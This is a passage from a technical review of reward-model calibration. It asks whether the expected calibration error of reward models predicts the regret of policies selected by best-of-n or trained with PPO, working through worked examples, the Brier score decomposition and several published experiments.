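A model's accuracy differs from its average confidence by at most its ECE, because the difference is the weighted sum of the gaps in the bins, and ECE is the weighted sum of their absolute values. If average confidence is 0.85 and ECE is 0.02, accuracy is between 83% and 87%. This bound has little practical use, since anyone with the labels to compute ECE can also compute accuracy directly.

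Disagreement among annotators also limits how confident a calibrated model can be. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, no model can predict their choices correctly more than 70% of the time, so a calibrated model can't be more than 70% confident.

### Averaging over unlike prompts

The identity concerns average accuracy, which can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 on every pair. It always ranks the better answer first on the easy half of the prompts, but only 20% of the time on the hard half, perhaps because it scores fluent answers higher and the fluent answers to hard questions are usually wrong. Its overall accuracy is (100% + 20%)/2 = 60%, which equals its confidence, so its ECE is zero.

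On the hard prompts, users would be better off with whichever answer the model ranks lower. Whether the model is worth using at all depends on the cost of its mistakes. Say that each prompt comes with two answers, and that returning the worse one costs 0.1 on an easy prompt and 1 on a hard one. The average regrets are

- with the model: 0.5 × 0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.40
- with a coin toss: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.275.

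A perfectly calibrated model with above-chance accuracy can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. ECE gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how much is at stake.

Computing ECE separately for the two kinds of prompt shows the problem, because it is 0.4 for each, but this works only if someone has already thought to separate them. A temperature, even one fitted to the hard prompts alone, can reduce the model's confidence on those prompts towards 0.5 but can't reverse the order of the answers.

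### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with sharpness, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. In the notation used for ECE, with f̄ for the overall frequency,

Brier score = Σ (n_b / n)(c_b − f_b)² − Σ (n_b / n)(f_b − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄).

The formula is exact when all the predictions in a bin are equal. The first term measures miscalibration and resembles ECE with squared gaps. The second is the resolution, which is large when the bins have very different observed frequencies. The third is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which no model can change. Miscalibration raises the Brier score and resolution lowers it, and a lower score is better. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, notes that all strictly proper scoring rules split up in a similar way. Under these rules, which include the log loss, a forecaster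 does best only by reporting the true probability.

If every pair appears in both orders, f̄ is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.25 for every reward model. For the 100 pairs, with each of the three groups and its mirror image in separate bins, the terms are:

| Scores multiplied by | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 0.0225 | 0.0350 | 0.2375 |
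| 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.0350 | 0.2166 |
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0350 | 0.2225 |
| 2 | 0.0295 | 0.0350 | 0.2445 |

Rescaling the scores changes only the miscalibration, unless the multiplier is zero, which gives every answer the same score. Doubling the scores makes the model sharper, because it moves the probabilities further from 0.5, but doesn't change its resolution. Sharpness corresponds to resolution only in a calibrated model, where predictions equal observed frequencies.

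The model that was right on all easy prompts and 20% of hard ones has no miscalibration, but its resolution is only 0.01, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. If its probabilities matched its accuracy on each kind of prompt, its resolution would be 0.17 and its Brier score 0.08. Averaging over the two kinds of prompt leaves its ECE at zero but lowers its resolution.

Resolution differs from ranking ability, though. If you reverse the sign of every score, the same pairs stay grouped together, so the resolution is still 0.035, but accuracy drops from 67% to 33%.

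The Brier score can also mislead about ranking, as one of Roitman's examples shows. Of 1,000 emails, 60% are spam. The first filter assigns 0.6 to every email, so it is calibrated but can't rank them. The second assigns 0.95 to 500 emails, of which 400 are spam, and 0.05 to the other 500, of which 200 are spam. This filter is badly miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.25, but it partly separates spam from the other emails. Its Brier score is 0.2725, worse than the first filter's 0.24. Applying an increasing function that maps 0.95 to 0.8 and 0.05 to 0.4 removes all the miscalibration and improves the score to 0.20.

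### An experiment with corrupted labels

In 2024, Shen and colleagues showed that worse training data can lower a reward model's ECE. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs from four preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. For a model built on Llama2-7B-chat and trained on UltraFeedback, swapping 30% of the labels reduced the ECE on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the model kept 93.6% of its best accuracy. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy.

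The arithmetic of swapped labels explains most of this. Suppose annotators prefer the first answer with probability q. After 30% of labels are swapped, the first answer carries the "chosen" label with probability

q′ = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, so that q′ − 0.5 = 0.4(q − 0.5).

If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, a 90% preference becomes 66% and a 55% preference becomes 52%. Every preference moves to 40% of its original distance from 0.5, and each stays on the same side of 0.5 as long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped. A model that learns these weaker preferences gives less confident probabilities in the same order. Shen and colleagues observed this pattern as they added noise, with the predicted probabilities gathering around 0.5.

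The ECE fell because the original model was overconfident and the noise offset that error. A calibrated model would have become underconfident. The 100 pairs illustrate both outcomes if we assume that the noise moves each prediction 60% of the way to 0.5. With doubled scores, which make the model very overconfident, the ECE falls from 0.158 to 0.039. With the original scores, it rises from 0.060 to 0.078 because the correction is too large.

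Noisy labels reduce accuracy somewhat because they carry less information. By a rough calculation for nearly even pairs, a signal 40% as strong requires about six times as many comparisons (1/0.4²) for the same precision. Shen and colleagues' datasets were probably large enough to offset much of this loss. Even on the dataset where extra data helped most, doubling the training set improved accuracy by only 2.4% to 4.7% on average, depending on the model.

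The experiment used models that are now old, and it reports ECE for only one combination of model and dataset. But the arithmetic implies an effect in the same direction whenever a reward model is sufficiently overconfident. A developer who chose between the two UltraFeedback models by ECE would have picked the one trained on corrupted labels.

### From probabilities to order and back

Probabilities guarantee the right order if they are right for every pair. Let η be the true probability that annotators prefer the first answer of a given pair. If p = η for every pair, then p is above 0.5 exactly when most annotators prefer the first answer. The order is still correct whenever the error |p − η| is smaller than |η − 0.5|, so errors below 0.05 don't change the order of any pair on which annotators split at least 55 to 45.

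ECE doesn't measure these individual errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel among pairs that received the same p. ECE is never larger than the average individual error, but it can be much smaller. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the ECE is zero. If annotators there always choose the better answer, η is 0 or 1 for every pair. The individual error is then 0.4 on the 60% of pairs that the model orders correctly and 0.6 on the other 40%, so the average is 0.48.

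If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, correct pair probabilities also determine the differences between scores. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that the best scoring function is then the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. But if preferences are cyclic, no ranking or set of scores can be correct. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The training loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which implies a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

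A similar guarantee holds for verifiers. Their ranking ability is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, cite a 2011 result by Stéphan Clémençon and Sylvain Robbiano:

best possible AUC − model's AUC ≤ (average of |p − η|) / (s(1 − s)),

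where p is now the verifier's probability for an answer, η the true probability that it is correct, and s the share of correct answers overall. If half of the answers are correct, an average error of 0.02 costs at most 0.08 in AUC. Once again the bound depends on the error for each individual answer, and one can't replace it with ECE. AUC also compares answers to different prompts, so a high value doesn't ensure a good order within any one prompt, which is all that best-of-n uses.

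Narasimhan and Agarwal contributed the reverse direction, from a good ranking to good probabilities. Scores alone can't supply the probabilities, since any increasing function of them would give the same ranking. They therefore use a sample of labelled examples and apply isotonic regression, which finds the increasing function of the scores that best fits the labels. It sorts the examples by score and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever a group of examples has a higher frequency of positive labels than the next group up, it merges the two and gives them their combined average, until the frequencies never fall as the scores rise. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) had already used this method on models trained purely to rank, with good results in practice.

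Narasimhan and Agarwal proved that, with unlimited data, the converted model is calibrated and ranks at least as well as the original. They also bounded its squared error, measured as the average of (p − η)²:

average of (p − η)² ≤ √(8s(1 − s) × AUC shortfall),

where the shortfall is the difference between the best possible AUC and that of the original model. Because of the square root, the guarantee is weak. With half of the examples positive, a shortfall of just 0.005 still allows a squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 in each probability. Estimating the function from a finite sample adds a term that exceeds 1 even with 10,000 examples, so at that size the theorem guarantees nothing.

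Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained a ranking model on a third of a dataset of 4,601 emails, discarded that third, and used small parts of another third to convert the model's scores into probabilities. When few new labels were available, the converted model had a lower squared error on the remaining emails than a probability model trained from scratch on the same labels. With more labels, training from scratch worked better, because the quality of the original ranking limited the converted model.

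## Does expected calibration error predict regret in experiments?

In theory, a reward model can have a low ECE and still rank responses poorly, or the reverse. Among the reward models that developers train in practice, though, better-calibrated ones might still tend to lead to better choices. Wen and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, and concluded that ECE "does not show a significant correlation with regret". The paper is mainly about ranking accuracy, and the ECE result takes up one sentence and one row of a table. Their conference slides don't mention it.

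### Ten reward models, ninety pairs

Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets into 112,400 comparisons and kept 7,052 of them for validation. They trained ten reward models from Meta's language model Llama-3-instruct-8B. For each one, they randomly chose a different share of the training labels and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They used each model in turn as the golden reward, with the other nine as its proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

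The policy was the same Llama model. For best-of-n, it generated 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, and each of the ten reward models scored every answer. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on each reward model, using PPO without a KL penalty.

To measure how far each proxy was from the golden reward, they took five answers per prompt, which gave ten pairs per prompt and 27,330 pairs in total. They computed each proxy's ECE from these pairs, counting a pair as right if the proxy ranked its two answers in the same order as the golden reward. They computed ranking accuracy from pairs formed in the same way.

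### The share of the gain that a proxy keeps

Wen and colleagues estimate regret with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average golden reward of a policy's answers. π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised for the golden reward with the same settings. In the earlier four-answer example, a random choice has an average golden reward of 0.55, the best answer has 0.9, and the proxy's choice has 0.7. The NDR is therefore (0.7 − 0.55)/(0.9 − 0.55) = 0.43.

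The NDR is the share of the possible gain that the proxy keeps. It is 1 when the proxy did as well as the golden reward, 0 when optimisation achieved nothing, and negative when optimisation did harm. A higher NDR is better, even though the paper calls it regret, so the positive correlation that Wen and colleagues report between accuracy and "regret" means that more accurate reward models tended to keep more of the gain. Regret in the usual sense is 1 − NDR, the share of the gain that was lost.

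### What the correlations were

The main comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the proxies in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Measure of the proxy | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO | MRR, best-of-n | MRR, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.173 | 0.063 | 0.364 | 0.382 |
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.586 | 0.567 |
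| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.554 |
| Best-of-5 gain | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.543 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 | 0.649 | 0.583 |

Suppose you compare two proxies and guess that the one with the better value on some measure will keep more of the gain. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.173 means you'd be right about 56% of the time, and 0.063 means 52%. With ranking accuracy, you'd be right about 74% of the time. Even accuracy measured with two answers per prompt predicted this far better than ECE measured with five.

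The highest Spearman correlations came from ξ, a statistic that Sourav Chatterjee published in 2020. To compute it, sort the N answers to a prompt by golden reward, write down their proxy ranks R in that order, and add up the jumps between neighbours:

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ |R_(i+1) − R_i| / (N² − 1).

When a proxy agrees perfectly on the order of five answers, all the jumps are 1 and ξ is 0.5. Exactly reversing the order also gives 0.5, so ξ is safe to use only when no proxy ranks answers backwards.

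The best-of-5 gain is the NDR for a choice among five answers. It measures almost the same thing as the outcome on a smaller scale, yet its correlation with the best-of-1,280 result was only 0.666. The practical ceiling in this experiment is therefore roughly 0.7 rather than 1, and ECE's correlation of 0.173 looks weak compared with that.

The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) tests whether a measure can find the best proxy. For each golden model, one takes the proxy that looks best on the measure, finds the rank of its policy by NDR, and divides 1 by that rank. The MRR is the average of these values. Someone who chose among nine proxies at random would expect

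(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/9) / 9 = 2.829 / 9 = 0.314.

With ten golden models and independent random choices, the average would typically be within about 0.085 of this value. The results for ECE, 0.364 and 0.382, are both inside that range, so choosing the proxy by its ECE worked little or no better than choosing at random.

The correlations between ECE and NDR are weak, and their direction is unclear. Low ECE and high NDR are both good, so a useful ECE should correlate negatively with NDR unless its sign is reversed first. Wen and colleagues report positive correlations without saying whether they reversed the sign. If they did, the better-calibrated proxies kept slightly more of the gain; otherwise, they kept slightly less.

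### Did the design hide a relationship?

Several features of the experiment could have pushed ECE's correlation towards zero. The following points are inferences from its design, and Wen and colleagues didn't test them.

The first concerns the flipped labels. Flipping labels makes a reward model somewhat less accurate, and it also pulls its margins towards zero, as the corrupted-label experiment of Shen and colleagues showed. A model that starts out overconfident will then pass through good calibration on its way to underconfidence. Take three invented proxies:

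| Share of labels flipped | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| High | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

ECE equals the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence when the errors in all bins have the same direction. The best and worst of the three proxies have the same ECE, and the rank correlation between ECE and accuracy is zero. Average confidence minus accuracy would rank all three correctly because it keeps the direction of the error, which ECE discards by taking absolute values.

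The choice of labels also affects the ECE. The golden order contains no noise, so a proxy with modest margins looks underconfident. Even an exact copy of the golden model, with an NDR of 1, would have an ECE of 0.25 if its average confidence were 75%. A worse proxy with the same confidence and an accuracy of 75% could have an ECE of zero, so a proxy's ECE can fall when it agrees less often with the golden model. Randomly drawn labels like those of Zhou and Biyik would avoid this problem.

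The training loss also limits overconfidence. Wen and colleagues add a penalty on squared scores to the Bradley-Terry loss, with a weight of 0.01. Their printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would encourage scores to grow without limit, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint. Suppose the two scores in a pair lie equally far above and below zero. If the labels always favour the same answer, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin widens, but the penalised loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.9, or 98% confidence. If the labels favour one answer 90% of the time, the penalty lowers the loss-minimising confidence only from 90% to 89%. The penalty therefore has little effect on ordinary pairs and mostly prevents extreme margins.

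ECE looks most useful when a model is extremely overconfident, because it then nearly equals the error rate. The ten models trained with this penalty, most of them on partly flipped labels, are unlikely to be that overconfident, but reward models that other developers train without such a penalty may well be.

These objections weaken the result as evidence about reward models in general. But the experiment was precise enough to detect a useful predictor, since accuracy predicted regret well on the same proxies and policies.

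### How much can ten models show?

The 90 pairs aren't independent observations. Each reward model appears in 18 of them, nine times as the golden reward and nine times as a proxy. In the PPO experiment, each model has a single training run, which supplies the policy being tested in nine pairs and the baseline in the other nine, so one unusually good or bad run could shift all 18 results.

The published error bars show how much the result depends on the choice of test answers, but not how much it would change with ten new reward models. Wen and colleagues drew new sets of test answers 64 times, using the same ten reward models and policies each time, and reported how much the correlations varied. The correlation for ECE in best-of-n, 0.173 ± 0.016, is therefore about ten standard errors from zero only for those reward models and policies.

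By a rough calculation, with 90 independent pairs, ECE's correlation of 0.173 would have a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.37, and accuracy's correlation of 0.656 would have one from 0.52 to 0.76. ECE would then clearly be the worse predictor. With ten independent observations, the intervals would widen to between −0.5 and 0.7 for ECE and between 0.05 and 0.9 for accuracy, and overlap. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases. The data are good evidence that ECE isn't a strong predictor among these models, but they can't rule out a moderate correlation among other models.

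All ten models also share a base model, most of their training data and a loss function. The reward models that developers choose between in practice differ in all three. Wen and colleagues ran a check on public reward models, but it covered only accuracy.

### Accuracy is an imperfect predictor too

Wen and colleagues also asked how accuracy ought to relate to overoptimisation in the simplest case. They assume that the proxy reward is the golden reward plus independent noise, r = r* + z, and that both parts are normally distributed, with variances σ_r² and σ². The expected golden reward of an answer with proxy reward c is then d × c, where

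d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

They call d the degree of overoptimisation, although a higher d is better, as with the NDR. At d = 1 all of the proxy reward is real, and at d = 0.5 half of it is noise.

For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in golden reward and the difference in proxy reward are both normal, with correlation ρ = √d. The proxy orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, which gives

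accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Wen and colleagues write this probability as an integral and solve it numerically, but the closed form is a standard result for normal distributions. Inverting the closed form gives d = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

The same assumptions also give the NDR for best-of-n. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that the expected share of the gain kept is ρ, however many answers there are to choose from. Combining the two results gives:

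| Accuracy | d | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Both columns increase almost linearly with accuracy over this range. In such a setting, accuracy would completely determine regret, and ECE would not help predict it.

The formula for the share of the gain kept is reasonably accurate on real data. Landesberg used five language models as judges to score answers to 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and measured the gain from picking the answer each judge scored highest out of four. After removing differences between prompts, the correlations between the judges' scores and the reference scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. The share of the gain kept was within six percentage points of the correlation for all five judges.

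The relationship between accuracy and overoptimisation was looser in Wen and colleagues' experiment, with outliers far from the predicted line. They illustrate this with two golden models, for which the proxies had accuracies of roughly 70% to 80%. When the golden model was trained on unflipped labels, the golden reward showed hardly any sign of falling as best-of-n selection became stronger. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the golden reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies.

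Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, and Wen and colleagues conclude that variables other than accuracy affect the outcome. Since nearly all the proxies failed against the same golden model, that model may be part of the cause. For example, its flipped labels may have trained it to give low scores to answers that the other nine rate highly, and testing the proxy alone couldn't reveal this.

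The test data also affect how well accuracy predicts regret. On the original RewardBench answers, Wen and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. When they split the prompts by subject, accuracy on code correlated at 0.717 with the best-of-n result on code but at only 0.244 with the result on mathematics. In PPO, even accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.145 with the result on the same subject. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one type of prompt affects the answers to others.

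The choice of answers can matter even more. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems. It measured overoptimisation as the area between the golden and proxy reward curves, divided by the area under the golden curve. For one policy, the reward models' accuracy at telling human solutions from the answers of an unaligned GPT-4 explained only 3% of the variation in this measure, while the same models' accuracy at picking one correct answer over nine wrong ones, taken from a range of models, explained 94%. This is another reason for caution about ECE, because Wen and colleagues' comparison used one way of choosing the answers, and ECE might do better or worse with others.

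A narrow range of accuracies makes prediction harder still. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Their accuracies on the HelpSteer3 benchmark all fell between 73% and 76%, and the correlation with the quality of the trained policies was only 0.366. The accuracies of Wen and colleagues' proxies spanned about ten percentage points, still much less than the range among public reward models of different sizes and ages.

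### Later tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between ECE and regret. Later work has mostly followed up on the findings about accuracy. For instance, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) cites Wen and colleagues on the gap between benchmark accuracy and policy quality, and checks its own benchmark against best-of-n and PPO results. Kim and colleagues' 16 ways of testing a reward model all use some form of accuracy.

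In the closest later experiment, Landesberg compared five judges before and after recalibrating them with isotonic regression. Across all prompts and answers, the correlation between the judges' scores and the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the gain kept fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average. In theory, recalibration can change this share only through ties, and four of the five judges gave tied scores to more than half of the pairs.

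This is a cleaner test than a correlation across models, because the judges' ranking ability stayed fixed while their scores moved closer to the reference scale. It supports the claim that recalibration alone doesn't improve selection. But it isn't a replication, since Landesberg measured the improvement by correlation instead of ECE and didn't test whether judges that start out better calibrated also choose better.

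Landesberg also tried a correction that accounts for answer length and can therefore reorder the answers. The share of the gain kept rose by 2.6 points, but the judges' agreement with the reference order fell by 3.7 points on the pairs they didn't tie. Landesberg attributes both changes to length breaking many of the ties, which helped selection overall but often favoured the worse answer.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two training rewards derived from a language model judge. One tracked the true accuracy of the policy's answers about twice as closely as the other, but this advantage only partly carried over into a better policy. This comparison can show that better calibration sometimes helps, but two rewards are too few to establish a correlation.

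Evidence from public reward models suggests a closer link than Wen and colleagues found. On RewardBench 2, Thies and colleagues observed that models with a low top-1 ECE also tended to be accurate, and that top-1 ECE was most strongly associated with the overall leaderboard score. Label flipping may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Public models differ in size, base model and training data, so the stronger ones may be both more accurate and better calibrated. If many of them are very overconfident, ECE will also rise directly with their error rates.

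Thies and colleagues compared ECE with benchmark scores, not with regret. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and best-of-16 quality. Even if good calibration correlates positively with benchmark accuracy, it may not correlate positively with best-of-n quality. Given the 0.87 figure, the correlation between good calibration and best-of-n quality on the same models is certain to be positive only if the correlation between good calibration and benchmark accuracy is greater than √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49.

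## Which studies find that better-calibrated reward models do better?

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion from Wen and colleagues. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, they reported that reward models with a lower ECE led to policies whose answers GPT-4 preferred, and they advised developers to check ECE as well as accuracy.

### Training on conflicting preferences

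Zeng and colleagues studied reward models trained on several datasets with different preferences. They used five datasets: Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, OpenAssistant conversations, WebGPT's answers to questions, and summaries. They resampled each to about 40,000 training pairs. They built the reward models on Pythia, with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters, and on Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion.

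Mixing the datasets harmed calibration but not average accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a reward model trained on the mixture had an average accuracy of 70.1% and an ECE of 0.057. Five models, each trained on one dataset and tested on the same kind of data, averaged 69.3% and 0.033. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to "over-rewarding", meaning that training pushes some margins to extremes.

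Their remedy, MORE, adjusts the weight of each dataset in every training batch. It computes the gradient g_i of the loss on each dataset i, which is the direction and size of the change that dataset calls for. It then chooses non-negative weights λ_i that add up to 1 and minimise

‖Σ λ_i g_i‖².

If two gradients are at right angles and one is twice as long as the other, the longer one gets a weight of 0.2 and the shorter one 0.8. This keeps a single dataset from dominating the update. To save computation, MORE uses only the gradients of the final layer.

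To test the reward models, Zeng and colleagues had Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, write four answers to each training prompt from the helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each reward model, they then fine-tuned Alpaca on the answers with the highest scores. GPT-4 compared answers from the policy trained with MORE's scores to answers from the one trained with the plain mixture's scores. It judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties.

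| Reward model | Accuracy, mixture / MORE | ECE, mixture / MORE | MORE wins / ties / loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.8% / 64.3% | 0.0177 / 0.0109 | 44% / 22% / 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.6% / 65.9% | 0.0145 / 0.0078 | 45% / 21% / 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4% / 72.3% | 0.0284 / 0.0143 | 45% / 23% / 32% |

MORE won all three comparisons even though its accuracy was slightly lower each time, so accuracy on the test pairs can't explain the wins.

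Calibration can't explain them either, because the fine-tuning used only the top-scoring answer out of every four, and rescaling the scores wouldn't have changed which answer came first. MORE must have won because it ranked different answers first, a difference the test pairs didn't capture.

MORE may have shifted the balance between the two goals. Zeng and colleagues also report perplexity, which is low when a policy gives a set of texts a high probability. With the Llama 2 reward models, the MORE policy had a lower perplexity than the mixture policy on the helpfulness data (12.0 against 16.9) but a higher one on the harmlessness data (10.0 against 8.7). The pattern was the same for both Pythia models.

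The differences in ECE are also small for the amount of data. Each value in the table is the average of two ECEs, one from 2,352 helpfulness pairs and one from 2,312 harmlessness pairs. On sets of this size, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average ECE of about 0.011 if its confidences filled two of the ten bins evenly, and about 0.015 if they filled five. The Pythia differences of 0.007 could therefore be due to chance, though the Llama 2 difference of 0.014 is harder to explain that way.

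### A correlation from a handful of models

Zeng and colleagues base the claim of a correlation on a second experiment, in which they trained Llama 2 reward models with MORE on two to five datasets, starting with helpfulness and harmlessness and adding the others. ECE on helpfulness and harmlessness fell as they added datasets. They fine-tuned Alpaca with these reward models as before, and GPT-4 compared each policy with the same baseline, an Alpaca model fine-tuned on the preferred answers in the data. The reward models with lower ECE produced better policies.

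The comparison has four data points, one reward model for each number of datasets, and four points fall into perfect order by chance once in 24 times. The amount of training data also changed with ECE, from about 80,000 pairs for two datasets to about 200,000 for five, so the extra data may have improved both the calibration and the choice of answers.

Zeng and colleagues tested only this way of training a policy and wrote that the correlation needed to be checked with other methods. Within a year, Shen and colleagues lowered a reward model's ECE by corrupting its training labels, and Wen and colleagues found no useful correlation in either best-of-n or PPO. The 2023 result is still good evidence that two reward models with the same benchmark accuracy can produce different policies, but it doesn't show that calibration is the reason.

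### Calibration and the RewardBench 2 leaderboard

Thies and colleagues studied a much wider range of reward models and found a strong but imperfect correlation between top-1 ECE and the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Here "better" means more accurate at picking the one correct answer out of four.

The correlation was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a reward model notices off-topic answers. It was weakest for Math and for Precise Instruction Following, where answers must obey constraints that a program can check. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers can be more or less safe or relevant, so a model's confidence can rise gradually with their quality. In mathematics, one small mistake makes an answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

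Category size may also affect the correlations. RewardBench 2 has 495 Focus prompts and 450 Safety prompts, but only 183 for Math and 160 for Precise Instruction Following. If the ECE pools all the prompts, it mostly reflects the larger categories. Accuracy is also noisier in the smaller ones. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Factuality has 475 prompts and isn't among the categories with the strongest correlations.

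Part of the overall correlation could be arithmetic. Take a very overconfident model that gives one answer in each set of four a probability near 1 and the others a probability near 0, and let a be its accuracy. Its near-certain predictions make up a quarter of the pool and are too high by 1 − a. The other three quarters come true in a share (1 − a)/3 of cases, so they are too low by that amount. The top-1 ECE is

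¼ × (1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2.

An accuracy of 70% gives an ECE of 0.15, and 80% gives 0.10. Among models this overconfident, ranking by ECE gives the same order as ranking by accuracy. To check how much this matters, one could fit a temperature to each model on separate data and recompute the correlation.

Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on later uses, such as fine-tuning a language model, to future work.

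### Better calibration, similar policies

Zhou and Biyik measured both calibration and the performance of the resulting policies, but in simulated control tasks rather than language. Here "better" means a higher return, the total true reward a policy collects. Their reward models were small neural networks trained on 68 comparisons between short stretches of movement.

PreferenceEKF keeps track of many plausible settings of the network's weights and averages their predictions. After each comparison, it updates the range of plausible settings with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. Doing this for every weight would take too much computation, so the method works with 200 combinations of weights. It can also choose which comparison to request next by finding the one expected to reveal the most about the weights.

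Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of estimating uncertainty. In a simulated walking task, it had the lowest ECE and the second-lowest Brier score, averaged over three runs. They also trained policies on the rewards from all five methods across 12 tasks. The returns were equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. They were similar for all five methods, so PreferenceEKF's lower ECE in the walking task did not come with higher returns.

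PreferenceEKF predicted preferences better than most of its rivals, and most of that advantage seems to come from how it estimates the weights rather than how it chooses comparisons. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by the area under its test log-likelihood curve, which is larger when a model learns faster. Choosing comparisons actively instead of at random raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). When every method chose comparisons actively, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than an ensemble of five networks, 0.21 higher than a Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout. Better calibration is probably part of the advantage, since log-likelihood improves with calibration as well as with sharpness.

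The similar returns are only weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter. The policies learned from fixed recordings of movement, and Zhou and Biyik note that when all the recordings come from experts, policies trained this way largely imitate the recordings, and the rewards have little effect. The recordings in their tasks ranged from poor to expert, so the rewards probably mattered more in some tasks than in others.

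### How a common cause creates a correlation

Calibration can correlate with ranking ability even if neither affects the other, because both can depend on the quality of the model and its data. With more data, a reward model gains less from memorising its training pairs, so it becomes less overconfident, and it also learns a better ranking. Careful developers may also improve both, for instance by stopping training when the loss on held-out pairs begins to rise.

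A simple model shows why the correlation would depend on which reward models one compares. Let q be a model's general quality, and suppose that

ranking ability = q + e and calibration = q + u,

where e and u are independent influences with a standard deviation of 1. If q has standard deviation s, the correlation between ranking ability and calibration is s²/(s² + 1). Public reward models differ in size, age and training data, so s is large for them. With s = 2 the correlation is 0.8. Reward models built alike differ much less in general quality, and with s = 0.5 the correlation is 0.2. This could reconcile the strong correlation on the leaderboard with the weak one among Wen and colleagues' ten similar models.

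Size is the obvious candidate for a common cause, but the evidence on it is mixed. Zeng and colleagues report average accuracy and ECE over all five datasets for each size of reward model:

| Reward model | One dataset each | Plain mixture | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5%, 0.036 | 62.4%, 0.054 | 63.3%, 0.036 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.1%, 0.034 | 64.0%, 0.046 | 64.0%, 0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.3%, 0.033 | 70.1%, 0.057 | 70.3%, 0.046 |
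| Llama 2 13B | 71.5%, 0.028 | 70.9%, 0.056 | 70.3%, 0.050 |

When each model learned from one dataset, the larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. With MORE, the larger models were more accurate but had a higher ECE, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest ECE would have picked the least accurate one.

*RewardUQ* also found that increasing model size improved accuracy more reliably than it improved calibration. It compared models built on Qwen 3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork versions of Qwen 3 that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, and starting from the Skywork versions raised it further, but the researchers suspected that the larger models were more overconfident. They also capped ECE when choosing training settings, which narrowed the differences in calibration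 they could observe.

### What a controlled test would hold fixed

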